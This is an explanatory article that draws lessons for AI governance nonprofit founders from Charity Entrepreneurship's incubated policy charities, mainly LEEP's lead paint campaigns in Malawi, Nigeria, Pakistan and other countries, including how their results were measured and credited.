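# What AI governance founders can learn from incubated policy advocacy charities

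## How incubated policy charities are set up, and what AI governance nonprofits do

A policy advocacy charity is a nonprofit that mainly works to persuade governments to adopt, change or enforce a rule. People who already know a field usually start such groups, as doctors did with many anti-smoking campaigns. Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme of the London nonprofit Ambitious Impact, instead researches which charities ought to exist and then recruits people to found them. In this process, called incubation, the programme selects founders, matches them in pairs, gives them a researched idea, trains them and provides seed money. Many of the resulting charities deliver health services or work on farm animal welfare, but several lobby governments. The best known of these, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), campaigns against lead in paint and has worked with governments and manufacturers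 in over 40 countries, according to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

AI governance nonprofits try to shape the laws, standards or company policies that govern how people build and use AI. Several are also small and only a few years old. Their founders have to decide early what to ask for and whom to ask, often before they can tell whether their approach is working. The incubated lobbying charities have faced the same decisions, and some of their results are easier to measure.

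### From a researched idea to a seed grant

LEEP came out of the 2020 round, which began with research. According to *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020*, Charity Entrepreneurship quickly sorted 256 policy ideas down to 31, spent two hours on each of those, and chose seven for eighty-hour reports. Each report starts with the considerations most likely to rule the idea out, before the researchers talk to experts. They then score the idea with a weighted factor model, which combines grades on several criteria and counts some more than others, and a cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good each dollar would do.

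Charity Entrepreneurship's *2020 Top Charity Ideas* reports that two policy ideas remained: tighter regulation of lead paint and higher taxes on alcohol. The researchers compared them using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Because lead also lowers what children go on to earn, the researchers used a DALY-equivalent, which treats a set amount of income as worth one DALY. They forecast that averting one DALY-equivalent would cost $156 through lead paint regulation and $96 through alcohol taxation.

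Yet the researchers were warier of alcohol taxes, the cheaper idea. A powerful industry lobby and much of the public oppose these taxes, and the researchers expected donors to hold back. Lead paint had few defenders, and the UN Environment Programme already offered a model law. The main doubt about founding a lead paint charity came from the International Pollutants Elimination Network, which had helped to pass lead paint rules in over 20 countries. Its staff thought that a lack of money was limiting progress, and that supporting existing groups might do more good than founding another. The case for a new charity rested largely on countries in sub-Saharan Africa where the network had no partner.

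Charity Entrepreneurship is highly selective. According to its *Presenting: 2020 Incubated Charities*, it received thousands of applications for a round that produced five charities. But its recruiters do not look for a particular career or degree, and according to its *Incubation Program*, potential matters more than experience. The typical recruit for a policy idea is therefore a generalist founder, meaning someone with no earlier career in the charity's policy field.

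Participants find co-founders during training. Charity Entrepreneurship's 2020 timetable had two weeks of classes and team exercises, three weeks of projects in different groups and four weeks in final groups, so participants could try working with several people before choosing one. The course still takes about two months, full time, and founders leave with a first-year plan and budget. *Non-profit Entrepreneur*, a job listing for the February 2026 cohort, lists a stipend of about £1,900 a month.

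At the end, the founders pitch to a network of donors, who decide within a week. Over 80% of the proposed charities have received money. LEEP received $60,000, which its co-founders, Jack Rafferty and Lucia Coulter, expected to last for most of the first year (*Introducing LEEP*, 2020). They were the whole team at that point, and they used the same post to ask for advisers with experience of lead regulation or political advocacy. Grants have grown since. The job listing gives a usual range of £100,000 to £150,000, and the four charities in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) shared $696,000, an average of $174,000 each. Most founders pay themselves between £30,000 and £45,000, so two salaries take up more than half of a typical grant, which gives the founders roughly a year to find out whether the idea works.

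### Why choose lobbying over services

A charity that wins a change in the law pays for its own staff and some evidence, whereas one that hands out medicine pays for every patient it reaches. The new rule covers a whole population, and the state and the regulated companies bear most of the running cost. *Informational lobbying*, a review of research on whether lobbying works, illustrates the possible leverage with the car industry. Americans bought nearly half a trillion dollars' worth of new vehicles in 2019, and the industry spent about $70 million on lobbying, around 0.01% of that. But car makers provide jobs and have long-standing access to policymakers, and the review leaves open whether people lobbying for altruistic ends can get the same leverage.

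The drawback is that most attempts may fail. Charity Entrepreneurship's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of Different Cause Areas and Charity Ideas* (2020) rates health policy highly for direct cost-effectiveness but warns that a charity's chance of having little or no impact is much higher than average. It also notes that a service such as text-message reminders for vaccinations can partly succeed. Lobbying is closer to all or nothing, because a bill that fails by a few votes doesn't protect anyone.

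An incubator can tolerate those odds more easily than a founder can. Suppose each attempt costs $300,000 and one in ten succeeds. The one success then has to justify $3 million of spending, which a national health law might well do, but nine pairs of founders have spent years on campaigns that failed. Failure is common across the whole programme, not only in policy. *Impact evaluation of Animal Ask*, a review of a research group from the 2020 round, infers from Ambitious Impact's own 2023 assessment of 50 charities that between 20% and 60% of them had no measurable impact.

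### What counts as a win

Advocates use the word "ask" for the specific action they request of a government or company, such as a legal limit on lead in paint. When the government agrees, the work is seldom over. South Africa's tax on sugary drinks, which Giving What We Can's *Health policy* uses as an example, makes it easy to separate five stages of a policy win:

1. Commitment: a minister promises to bring in the tax.
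2. Adoption: the tax becomes law, as it did in December 2017, with effect from April 2018.
3. Enforcement: officials check what drinks companies owe and penalise those that do not pay.
4. Compliance: the companies pay, or put less sugar in their drinks.
5. Final effect: people take in less sugar, and fewer of them fall ill.

A campaign can stall between any two of these, so counting laws can overstate progress. The Philippines limited lead in paint to 90 parts per million in 2015, but testing in 2017 still found more than that in 23% of paints, and over 10,000 parts per million in 12%. Rafferty, who cited the figures in the discussion under the LEEP launch post, thought enforcement might be the problem.

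Bloomberg Philanthropies' obesity programme led a campaign for the South African tax, but Giving What We Can acknowledges that it is hard to know how much the campaign contributed to the outcome. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the organisation's work. Animal Ask splits a policy's chance of success into a baseline, which exists without any lobbying, and whatever the lobbying adds. If a bill has a 20% chance of passing unaided and a campaign raises that to 30%, the campaign has added ten percentage points. If the bill passes, the campaigners can fairly claim about a third of the benefit, because in two cases out of three it would have passed anyway. Often the rule would have come eventually, and then the sensible measure is how many years earlier it takes effect because of the advocacy.

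### Kinds of AI governance nonprofit

AI governance nonprofits differ mainly in whom they try to influence. Research institutes write for the officials who draft rules and for other advocates, who use their analysis. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project that charts the people and organisations involved, lists the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as research institutes.

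Lobbying groups talk directly to legislators and their staff, usually about a particular bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, based in Washington, spent $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026, much of it on outside firms, according to Legis1. In September 2026 the group opened an arm to work with lawmakers in all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

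Public campaigns try to persuade voters and, through them, legislators. One coalition gathered more than 3,800 signatures in Massachusetts on a petition urging Congresswoman Lori Trahan not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. Encode, one of the groups in the coalition, announced the petition.

Watchdogs publish what companies and governments are doing so that journalists, regulators and the public can press them on it. For *Generative Influence* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen searched five years of lobbying records for lobbyists who had worked on AI. Watchdogs also monitor how laws are carried out after they pass. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, describes how 150 European groups worked together to protect human rights in the EU's AI Act. After the Act was adopted, civil society had to monitor its implementation because the European Commission and Parliament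 took steps to weaken its safeguards.

In practice the types overlap. The mapping project lists the Secure AI Project under think tanks and policy organisations, but the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* found that the Secure AI Project and Encode hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. It also found that the two groups combine lobbying with political donations and public campaigns.

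American tax law separates these activities more sharply. Donors to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary form of charity, can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organisation may not back or oppose candidates and may spend only a limited share of its budget on lobbying. Under the spending test that many charities choose, a group with a $500,000 budget can spend at most $100,000 a year on influencing legislation. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without a spending limit and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction and foundations find it harder to fund. Longterm Wiki lists Americans for Responsible Innovation as a 501(c)(4). Charity Entrepreneurship supports its incubated charities through a sponsor with 501(c)(3) status.

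### Ambitious Impact in 2026

Ambitious Impact planned three rounds for 2026. Two continued its usual work on farmed animals and global health. The third, announced in *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (Ambitious Impact, 2025), was meant to launch three to five organisations that would help donors give more effectively. The most recent cohort, on global health, ran from September to November. Samantha Kagel took over as chief executive from co-founder Joey Savoie in December 2025.

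For some policy ideas, the organisation has also stopped relying on generalists. It invited mid-career professionals to found two charities, one to improve how governments spend foreign aid and one to reduce salt in processed food (Ambitious Impact, 2026, *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program*). An earlier foreign aid charity, the Center for Effective Aid Policy, had closed in 2024 after struggling to persuade agencies from the outside. The salt charity was forecast to cost only $1 per DALY averted in Indonesia, but five consecutive rounds had passed without the organisation finding suitable founders. In 2027, founders in an animal-only round will mostly receive problems to explore instead of finished ideas (Aidan Alexander, 2026, *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals (applications open!)*).

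None of this includes AI governance, and there is no sign that Ambitious Impact has ever set out to incubate a group in that field. In the forum discussion *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023), Savoie wrote that the organisation did not expect to work on AI regardless of funding, and that it had turned down offers of money to do so. No one on the staff ranked AI as their top cause, which Savoie attributed to something close to epistemic scepticism, roughly doubt about how much anyone can know in the area. None of Ambitious Impact's posts on the same forum between August 2025 and August 2026 announces an AI round, and the plans for late 2027 cover health systems, livelihoods and economic growth.

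The nearest thing to an exception is Training for Good, an incubated charity. A commenter on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator* pointed out that it came to run two AI-related fellowships, though it didn't start with that focus. *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists several other options for people who want to found an AI group, including Atlas Computing, which looks for problems that nobody has taken responsibility for and recruits a leader for each.

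So the AI campaigns worth comparing with the incubated charities come from outside the incubator: the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington; ControlAI, which briefs British lawmakers; and the groups that pushed for transparency laws in California and New York. The comparison is useful because the incubated charities began with much the same training and modest funding but faced very different politics. LEEP had a narrow goal and almost no opponents. The tobacco tax campaigners had a clear goal but faced an organised industry, while the Center for Effective Aid Policy had a broad mission and few contacts inside the agencies it wanted to change. An AI governance founder may meet any of these conditions, sometimes in the same campaign. A disclosure rule for a handful of companies can be as narrow as a limit on lead in paint, but its opponents have far more money. Axios' *AI industry-backed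 group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a pro-industry political committee, aimed to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, and that its nonprofit offshoot would spend millions more on advertising without having to name its donors.

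## The lead paint campaign in Malawi

Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty founded LEEP in September 2020 with no contacts in Malawi and no background in lead policy. Coulter had been a doctor in Britain's National Health Service and Rafferty an NGO executive. In a review of its first year, LEEP (2021) described the original plan, which was to pick one country, test its paint, take the results to officials and get them to agree to act.

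Lead compounds make bright yellow and red pigments and help oil-based paint dry, so manufacturers add them. As the paint wears, it sheds dust and flakes, and young children swallow some of this while crawling. They absorb lead more readily than adults, and at that age it can permanently damage the brain.

To choose a country, the founders ranked every country with more than 300,000 births in the previous five years. They considered how much harm lead did there, whether the country had a lead paint law, how stable it was, and whether other groups were already at work. Malawi ranked highest. In the comments on the LEEP launch post, Rafferty mentioned a 2017 study in which 56% of Malawian paints contained more than 90 parts per million (ppm) of lead. He still put the chance of running the pilot there at only about 60%, partly because the founders did not know whether they could get meetings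 with politicians.

### The rules that already existed

The World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) recommend a limit of 90 ppm for lead in paint. UNEP's model law sets the same limit, so governments do not have to draft a law from scratch. LEEP also joined the Global Alliance to Eliminate Lead Paint, a partnership the two agencies lead to promote such laws. LEEP's founders therefore did not have to design a good rule or persuade anyone that lead is poisonous.

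Malawi had already banned lead paint. Two national standards, MS 280 and MS 388, allow no lead in emulsion or decorative oil gloss paint, according to Malawi24, a local news site. Coulter and Rafferty had planned to campaign for a law, and only learned that one existed after they started meeting people in Malawi in October 2020. They then only had to persuade an agency to enforce its own standard, and no longer needed a minister to sign anything.

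Coulter told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in a 2023 interview that the founders reached the Malawi Bureau of Standards by asking anyone with a relevant connection whom they should speak to, then asking each person they were referred to the same question. Before buying any paint, they met the Bureau and the Ministry of Health, confirmed that both were interested, and got approval for a study.

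### The first paint study

LEEP carried out the study in November and December 2020 with two environmental scientists from the University of Malawi, Stanley Kadammanja and Ephraim Vunain. The team visited more than 20 hardware and paint shops in Lilongwe, Blantyre and Zomba and bought 23 cans of oil-based household paint from eight brands. They chose white, yellow and red from each brand, or the nearest colours on sale. An accredited laboratory at the University of Wisconsin then measured the lead content of each dried sample.

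According to LEEP's *Study Results*, 57% of the paints (13 of 23 cans) and 75% of the brands (six of eight) exceeded the recommended limit of 90 ppm of lead. The worst can contained 17,000 ppm (1.7%), nearly 190 times the limit. The two brands imported from South Africa passed, but every brand made in Malawi failed in at least one colour.

The choice of colours made a large difference to the results. In the readings LEEP later published for each can, only two of the seven white or cream paints were over the limit, compared with 11 of the 16 coloured ones. An inspector who bought only white paint would have caught two of the six offending brands. Coulter told 80,000 Hours that regulators around the world buy only white paint by default.

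The study was also cheap. Each laboratory test costs about $27, and Coulter put the cost of a whole study at under $5,000. Collecting, drying and testing the paint takes two or three weeks.

### A commitment within three months

When LEEP presented the results, the Bureau's Director of Testing said staff had not been checking for lead because they thought manufacturers had stopped using it long ago. The Bureau called the findings a "wake-up call", according to LEEP's cost-effectiveness analysis of the programme (LEEP, 2021). In January 2021 the Bureau confirmed that it would start enforcing the standard immediately, and in April that it would collect paint samples to monitor compliance. The founders had expected that securing a commitment would take one to two years, but by their count it took less than three months from the start of their advocacy.

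Local test results worked so quickly because officials at the Bureau held a mistaken belief and had no stake in defending lead paint. The paints came from Malawian shops and broke the Bureau's own standard, so officials could not treat the problem as another country's. They had also approved the study before anyone knew the results. LEEP's government contacts told the founders that evidence from Malawi was key to the decision.

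Acting on the results was also easy. The Bureau already had laboratory equipment, twice-yearly monitoring rounds and a legally binding certification scheme for paint. LEEP estimated the extra cost to the government at $75,000 a year.

The earlier Malawian study had reported almost the same share of paints over the limit in 2017, yet three years later the Bureau still believed that lead paint was no longer used. Publishing the result had evidently not been enough. LEEP's main contribution may have been to show the numbers to an official who could act on them, and then to keep following up.

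LEEP spent $73,292 in its first year, about two-thirds of it on salaries. The money paid for nine meetings with Malawian officials, 18 with paint manufacturers, and early work in three other countries.

### Why the paint makers cooperated

Four local companies made all the lead paint in the study. Before the test, manufacturers generally told LEEP that they knew about lead in paint, but that if anyone was using it, it was another company. After seeing the results, all four said they were willing to switch to lead-free paint if the rule applied to every manufacturer.

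They attached that condition because a company that switches alone risks losing customers to competitors that still use cheaper lead pigments, a disadvantage that disappears if everyone has to switch. Lead-free yellow and red pigments for high-performance paints generally cost more than lead ones, as LEEP explained in a 2022 post about its second year. Manufacturers in Malawi took more interest in LEEP's help once the Bureau had set a date for phasing lead out, and some stressed that the Bureau had to enforce the rule against their competitors too.

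The extra cost of making paint without lead seems to have been modest. Some local paints were already lead-free, which suggested to LEEP that manufacturers could buy substitutes in Malawi at a comparable price. LEEP expected the initial expense of switching to be the bigger obstacle, and offered to reduce it. A paint technologist advised companies on new formulas for free. LEEP also looked for suppliers of the substitutes, since a company's usual supplier might not stock them, and offered to retest the new paints.

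Helping companies comply also made the campaign easier for officials, because it gave them less reason to worry about harming manufacturers. Governments do not want to damage a productive industry, and LEEP found that some regulators seem to get much of their funding from manufacturers' licence fees.

Some managers did not know that their paint contained lead. Suppliers sell lead pigments under names such as "Lemon Chrome" or "PY34", which the chemist who designs the formula would recognise but the manager may not. Across the countries where LEEP works, some companies have ordered substitutes within days of seeing their results.

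By the autumn of 2022, three of the four manufacturers in Malawi were working with LEEP on new formulas. Coulter recalled that some manufacturers asked whether the Bureau could really test paint and whether they had to change their formulas. In her experience, companies seldom do so until they expect consequences if they don't.

### Two and a half years later

Those consequences came slowly. The Bureau convened a technical committee and planned to introduce an updated, more enforceable standard by 30 November 2022. In late 2023, LEEP still said the Bureau had "taken steps" to update its standards.

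In September 2023 LEEP and the Bureau tested paint again. They bought 20 cans of oil-based household paint in Blantyre, matching the earlier brands and colours where they could and adding a brand that wasn't in the earlier sample. The same laboratory analysed the paint. The peer-reviewed paper *Lead levels of new solvent-based household paints in Zimbabwe and Botswana* (Kambarami, Coulter and colleagues, 2022) describes the sampling and testing method.

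According to LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results*, the share of matched paints with detectable lead fell from 60% to 33%. LEEP's accompanying press release, *Lead Paint Levels Reducing in Malawi, New Study Shows* (2023), reports a fall from 53% to 33% for what appears to be the same comparison.

The published readings suggest an explanation. LEEP could match 15 paints across the two studies, and the laboratory could detect lead at 60 ppm or more. In the first study, nine of the 15 paints (60%) contained at least 60 ppm. One of the nine, a green paint, measured exactly 60 ppm, and leaving it out gives 53%. The improvement is smaller still at the recommended limit of 90 ppm, with the number of paints over the limit falling from seven to five.

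Counting cans therefore shows only a slight change, and four of the five matched paints that still contained lead had more of it than before. One yellow paint went from 760 to 9,600 ppm. The highest reading in the study, 27,000 ppm, came from the brand that was new to the sample.

The results look better when brands are weighted by sales. LEEP asked manufacturers and shopkeepers how much each brand sold, and estimated that brands selling any lead paint had fallen from 67% of the market to 24%. Nearly all of that drop came from Rainbow, the most popular brand, with about 45% of the market. Its red paint appears to have had the most lead of any can in the first study, but in 2023 the laboratory found no lead in Rainbow's yellow, red or white paint.

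Three cans and a rough estimate of market share are little evidence for such a large result. The measure is also crude, because it treats a brand as wholly leaded if one colour fails, and counts all the paint the brand sells, including types that LEEP did not test. At the time of the study, Rainbow's manufacturer was still selling lead paint under a second brand, Medal, though it told LEEP that it changed Medal's formula soon afterwards. Still, children benefit much more when a market leader removes its lead pigments than when a small brand does, and a simple count of cans doesn't reflect that difference.

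By October 2023, the World Health Organization listed Malawi among 94 countries with controls on lead in paint, but that autumn five of the seven brands in the study were still selling paint containing lead.

### Fewer lead ingredients, more paint over the limit

Three of the remaining manufacturers publicly promised lead-free paint by dates between early and mid-2024. By spring 2025, after those dates had passed, one more manufacturer had switched completely, according to LEEP's *2024 in Review* (2025). Two had changed pigments, but their paint still contained traces of lead. The last two had placed bulk orders for lead-free pigments and expected to finish switching by mid-2025.

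Meanwhile, enforcement was becoming more practical. In 2024 LEEP signed an agreement with the Bureau that offered LEEP-funded testing and set targets for reducing lead in paint. LEEP and the advisory firm Instiglio also trained the Bureau's factory inspectors to recognise lead ingredients and sample brightly coloured paints, and gave them an inspection checklist. The Bureau then sent warning letters to manufacturers that were breaking the rule, more than three years after it had committed to immediate enforcement. LEEP thought that Malawi's market was now "very close to being completely lead-free".

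The next results were harder to interpret. According to LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026), the market share of brands that use lead-based ingredients had fallen from 89% in the first study to 4%. But the share held by brands over the recommended lead limit had risen from 35% in 2024 to 48%.

Both figures can be true because paint can contain lead that nobody meant to add. Two major manufacturers had contamination problems, and LEEP was still helping them look for the source. Their paints contained roughly 100 to 190 ppm of lead, which is 10 to 100 ppm over the limit. The worst paints in the first study had been thousands of ppm over.

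| | Late 2020 | September 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 23 cans, 8 brands, three cities | 20 cans, 7 brands, Blantyre | Not given in LEEP's annual review |
| Cans above 90 ppm | 13 | 9 | Not given |
| Market share of brands with lead, as first published | 67% | 24% | 4% use lead ingredients; 48% exceed the limit |
| Starting figure used for comparison | – | 67% | 89% |

LEEP has reported the starting figure as both 67% and 89%, and did not explain the change in its 2025 review. Both figures describe the first study, which LEEP usually dates to 2021, the year it presented the results. The laboratory readings cannot have changed, so the difference presumably comes from how LEEP estimated market shares. It may have revised its estimates or switched from the whole paint market to oil-based paint alone. Either way, it would be unsafe to conclude from the figures of 24% in 2023, 35%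 in 2024 and 48% in 2025 that the share over the limit had doubled. The rise from 35% to 48% is safer to cite because LEEP reported those two figures together.

Measured from the later starting figure, the market share of brands with lead ingredients fell by about 96%. The share of brands over the limit fell by about 46% from the same starting figure, assuming that all the brands in the 89% were over the limit to begin with. LEEP's *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026) credits Malawi with a fall of more than 50% in the market share of lead paint, but not more than 80%, although the fall in brands with lead ingredients would alone justify the higher figure.

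For children's health, the ingredient figure is probably the better guide. Dust from paint with 190 ppm of lead contains about a hundredth as much lead as dust from the worst paint in the first study. For enforcement, the 48% matters more, and it may make the industry look more compliant than it is, since Malawi's own standards allow no lead. With the same test results, founders would have to report a setback in 2025 if they had promised their donors compliance, but could report a success if they had promised less lead in paint. It would help founders to decide which of these a campaign is for before the results arrive.

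A company can stop buying a lead pigment as soon as it has a substitute, but to remove contamination it must first find the source. Warning letters may make the search more urgent without making it easier. The Bureau does not appear to have gone beyond such letters. LEEP counted only one country, Pakistan, where the authorities had penalised manufacturers by the end of 2025.

### How much of the change to credit to LEEP

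All these comparisons are between Malawi and its own past. They are good evidence that the paint changed, at least in the colours and brands that LEEP tested, but weaker evidence that the campaign caused the change. Pigment suppliers might have been dropping lead anyway, or Malawian companies might have wanted to match the lead-free imports from South Africa. LEEP could have checked by testing paint on the same dates in a similar country without a campaign. If lead levels had fallen by a similar amount there, the campaign would have deserved much less credit.

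There is some evidence that lead paint was not already declining in Malawi in the years before LEEP arrived. The share of Malawian paints with more than 90 ppm of lead was 56% in the 2017 study and 57% in LEEP's first study, and the share with more than 600 ppm was 37.5% in the 2017 study and 52% in LEEP's. This is only a rough comparison, because the two teams may have sampled different brands.

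The people involved also credit LEEP. Rainbow's spokesperson thanked it for bringing the problem to light, and the Bureau said it acted because of the paint study. When Coulter asked government partners what they would otherwise have done, she gathered that lead paint had not been on their agenda. These statements fit the order of events, although officials and companies that receive free testing and advice from LEEP have some reason to be generous in crediting it. The statements also don't show how long Malawi would have waited without LEEP. LEEP estimates that enforcement came eight years early, but calls this a guess.

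The studies also cannot separate the effects of the campaign's parts. Manufacturers got free technical help while the Bureau was setting deadlines, and the help and the deadlines may have depended on each other to work. Manufacturers became more interested when the Bureau set its date, which suggests that the help would have achieved less without the threat of enforcement. But the companies that doubted the Bureau's ability to test paint might not have responded to the threat alone.

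LEEP also did not measure whether children in Malawi had less lead in their blood. New paint would affect that only gradually. LEEP assumes in its model that the average home is repainted or replaced once every 50 years, so lead paint from before the campaign will stay on many walls for decades. Paint is also not the only source of lead. Researchers from the group Lead Research for Action sampled 747 products from 24 Malawian markets and found several other possible sources, including metal cookware and plastic foodware, according to a newsletter by Bonnifield, a health policy researcher at the Center for Global Development.

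## Repeating the lead paint campaign in 40 countries

After its first year, LEEP was working in three countries and had one government commitment, from Malawi. According to its 2025 review, by the end of that year it was working in 40 countries, home to 76% of births in low- and middle-income countries, and seven of them had adopted limits on lead in paint. It could expand this quickly because the problem is similar in each country. Lead turns up in the same kinds of paint, so officials can adopt the same limit and LEEP can use the same laboratory.

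### From the first paint study to the repeat study

LEEP turned its work in Malawi into a standard procedure, which starts with a paint study and, where possible, a government partner. Côte d'Ivoire's Ministry of Health asked for a study, which LEEP and the African Center for Environmental Health carried out in September 2023. They found hazardous levels of lead in 21 of 56 samples. A workshop to discuss the results followed in November, and another in May 2024, according to LEEP's *Major steps forward on lead paint regulation in Côte d'Ivoire*.

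In its second year, LEEP learned that a regulator with a finished draft rule may still need a local paint study before it can issue the rule. A study can also show that a campaign is unnecessary. In Botswana, every sample contained less than 100 ppm of lead, so LEEP focused elsewhere.

LEEP then looks for an agency to coordinate the work and agrees on goals with it. In *How LEEP Is Eliminating Lead Paint, One Country at a Time* (Gertler, 2026), LEEP's executive director, Clare Donaldson, explains that no ministry is naturally responsible for lead paint because it concerns health, the environment, trade and even education. The agencies meet in workshops to decide who will do what. The coordinating agency drafts the rule, and LEEP supplies technical comments and examples from other countries.

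The time this takes varies widely. Niger's government and LEEP tested paint in 2022 and found too much lead in 15 of 49 samples, according to LEEP. The worst sample contained 180,000 ppm, or 18%. According to LEEP, Niger still had no binding limit when officials met to discuss the results in March 2024. It adopted one in 2025, about three years after the study. The Democratic Republic of the Congo moved much faster. Its paint study began in July 2025, and officials had drafted and validated a regulation by December.

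A drafted regulation can still wait a long time for a minister's signature. In 2024, fewer countries adopted lead paint rules than LEEP had expected, partly, it said, because ministers had a backlog of regulations to sign. LEEP also thought its targets had been too ambitious.

While officials work on the rule, LEEP helps manufacturers replace their lead pigments. It found that a list of suppliers was one of the most useful things it could offer. By the end of 2024 it had contacted more than 200 pigment makers and distributors and tested over 70 pigments, and it could refer paint companies to more than ten suppliers. One pigment it tested was labeled "lead-free" but contained 4,000 ppm of lead. LEEP can reuse much of this work in the next country.

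Some manufacturers sell in many countries. In Ghana, LEEP found high levels of lead in an imported spray paint that it had also seen in Senegal, Angola, Rwanda and Niger. The manufacturer made about 28 million litres of paint a year, roughly as much as all the paint makers in Zimbabwe combined. LEEP travelled to the country where the company is based, and the company said it had switched to lead-free paint four months after LEEP first contacted it. Donaldson told Gertler about what appears to be the same company, in the United Arab Emirates. LEEP has since tested that company's paint and found it lead-free. Donaldson thought LEEP had probably played a part in the change but found it hard to say how much. The company was already selling lead-free paint in Europe, so it knew how to make it.

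Several agencies have to enforce a rule once it takes effect. Inspectors visit factories and shops, customs officers check imports, a laboratory tests samples and a regulator penalises offenders, and any of them can delay the others. LEEP found that inspectors may not know which products to suspect, that some manufacturers hide products from them, and that samples can wait a long time for testing. LEEP now trains officials in enforcement. In October 2025 it ran a two-day workshop for staff from two Ghanaian agencies, who audited a paint factory in Tema and practised buying samples from shops (Ghana Standards Authority [GSA], 2025).

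Finally, LEEP tests the same brands and colours again to find out whether the paint has changed.

### Working elsewhere while a government decides

Advocates spend much of their time waiting for a ministry to call a meeting, lawyers to review a draft or new pigments to arrive. LEEP's founders ran several campaigns in parallel so that when one stalled, they could move another forward. By the end of the second year they were working in nine countries and had a second government commitment. LEEP recommended the approach to other new policy groups, but only after a pilot. It also began hiring programme managers to handle up to three countries each.

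One person can manage several countries only if most of the work happens remotely. LEEP relied on WhatsApp, email and Zoom, and used interpreters on video calls with French-speaking officials in Niger and Portuguese-speaking officials in Angola. The calls went better than the founders had expected, and meeting remotely saved the time it takes to arrange formal visits.

But they learned some of their most useful lessons in person. Officials and manufacturers were more willing to answer sensitive questions once they had met the team, often over a meal or on a drive. LEEP learned on visits that managers may not know what is in their own paint. In the comments on its second-year post, LEEP advised others to start with people who know an agency but don't need to be persuaded themselves. It uses the first meeting with an official mainly to ask questions and agree on a second meeting.

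In many of the new countries nobody was working on lead paint, so LEEP had to find new partners. A contact introduced the team to Global Shapers, a network of young volunteers, where it recruited Guillermo Olmedo to run a paint study in Bolivia. For Angola, a friend with a large online following posted about LEEP's plans, and one of the replies led to an environmental group that could introduce LEEP to the government. Angola's government had a draft regulation by the end of 2025. Nasser Hassane, whom LEEP met while he was in Britain on a Chevening scholarship, worked on the study in Niger. Finding partners this way cost little, but it depended on luck and on the founders' willingness to follow up every reply.

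### Sending samples abroad

Many of the governments had no way to test paint for lead. The equipment costs about $30,000 to $50,000 and usually also needs glassware, a supply of gases and trained technicians. LEEP pays an American laboratory $27 a sample, and at that rate the price of the cheapest machine would pay for more than 1,100 tests. LEEP's paint studies usually cover about 50 or 60 samples.

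Officials still had reasons to want a local laboratory. One told LEEP that sending public money out of the country would be a drawback, and others seemed to dislike depending on foreign help. LEEP offered to pay for tests abroad temporarily, partly to show regulators how easy testing abroad is. This lets enforcement begin, but the regulator still depends on LEEP's money.

LEEP has also worked with researchers at Stanford and Mercer universities on a standard method for testing paint with portable X-ray devices, which would make tests cheaper and easier. In October 2026, the head of Uganda's environment agency said that the country's rules were adequate but that it still needed to build its capacity to detect lead (Araali, 2026, *Uganda has the law on lead paint. Now it needs the laboratory*).

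### Targets and results in 2025

LEEP publishes its targets for each step and then counts how many countries have reached that step. The table combines LEEP's goals for 2025 with its tracker for the end of that year.

| Step | End of 2024 | Goal for 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint study complete | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Regulation drafted | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Regulation in place | 2 | 7 | 7 |
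| Makers of over half the lead paint report steps to replace lead | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| Enforcement goals agreed with government | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Government has warned makers of over half the lead paint | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Repeat study finds lead paint's market share down by over 50% | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Repeat study finds it down by over 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LEEP did best on the steps it largely controls. It completed more paint studies than planned and met its goal for new regulations, but fell short on enforcement and on measured change in the paint. Part of the shortfall is due to timing, because a country that began in 2024 or 2025 is unlikely to have a repeat study yet. In 20 countries, most of the industry reports taking steps, but a company can count as taking steps if it has only ordered a new pigment. These reports are weaker evidence than the repeat paint tests done in three countries.

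LEEP's contribution to the seven regulations also varied. Burundi, Liberia, Niger, Peru and Sierra Leone adopted theirs in 2025, after LEEP had tested paint, commented on drafts and brought agencies together. The tracker also includes Malawi, which had banned lead paint before LEEP existed. The seventh is probably Nigeria, where another organisation had been campaigning for more than a decade.

That organisation was Sustainable Research and Action for Environmental Development (SRADev), a Nigerian nonprofit that had worked on lead paint with the International Pollutants Elimination Network since 2009. In 2017, it found too much lead in 40 of 54 paints. Its advocacy led a government agency to draft a regulation in 2020, but no one signed it. LEEP gave SRADev a grant in July 2023 and helped pay for a workshop that October. The government signed the regulation in November and published it in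 March 2024, which made it enforceable, according to LEEP's *Lead paint regulation and standard in Nigeria*.

LEEP's money seems to have helped at the right moment, but SRADev had done most of the work. Its director, Leslie Adogame, told EnviroNews Nigeria that civil society had helped to "midwife" a national process. This supports, at least in Nigeria, the network staff's suggestion to fund existing groups instead of a new charity. The partnership has continued. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that in late 2026 the environment ministry and SRADev, with LEEP's backing, gave the paint maker CAP an award for switching to paint with no added lead.

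### Pakistan's largest brands switch

Pakistan has produced the largest measured change. *‘The brighter the worse’*, by Siddiqui, Coulter and colleagues, reports that the first study there tested 60 paints from 21 brands in Karachi and found that 24 (40%) exceeded the legal limit, then 100 ppm. LEEP's *Progress on lead paint in Pakistan* noted that some of the offending brands claimed to be lead-free. In 2023 the national standards body, the PSQCA, lowered the limit to 90 ppm with LEEP's support.

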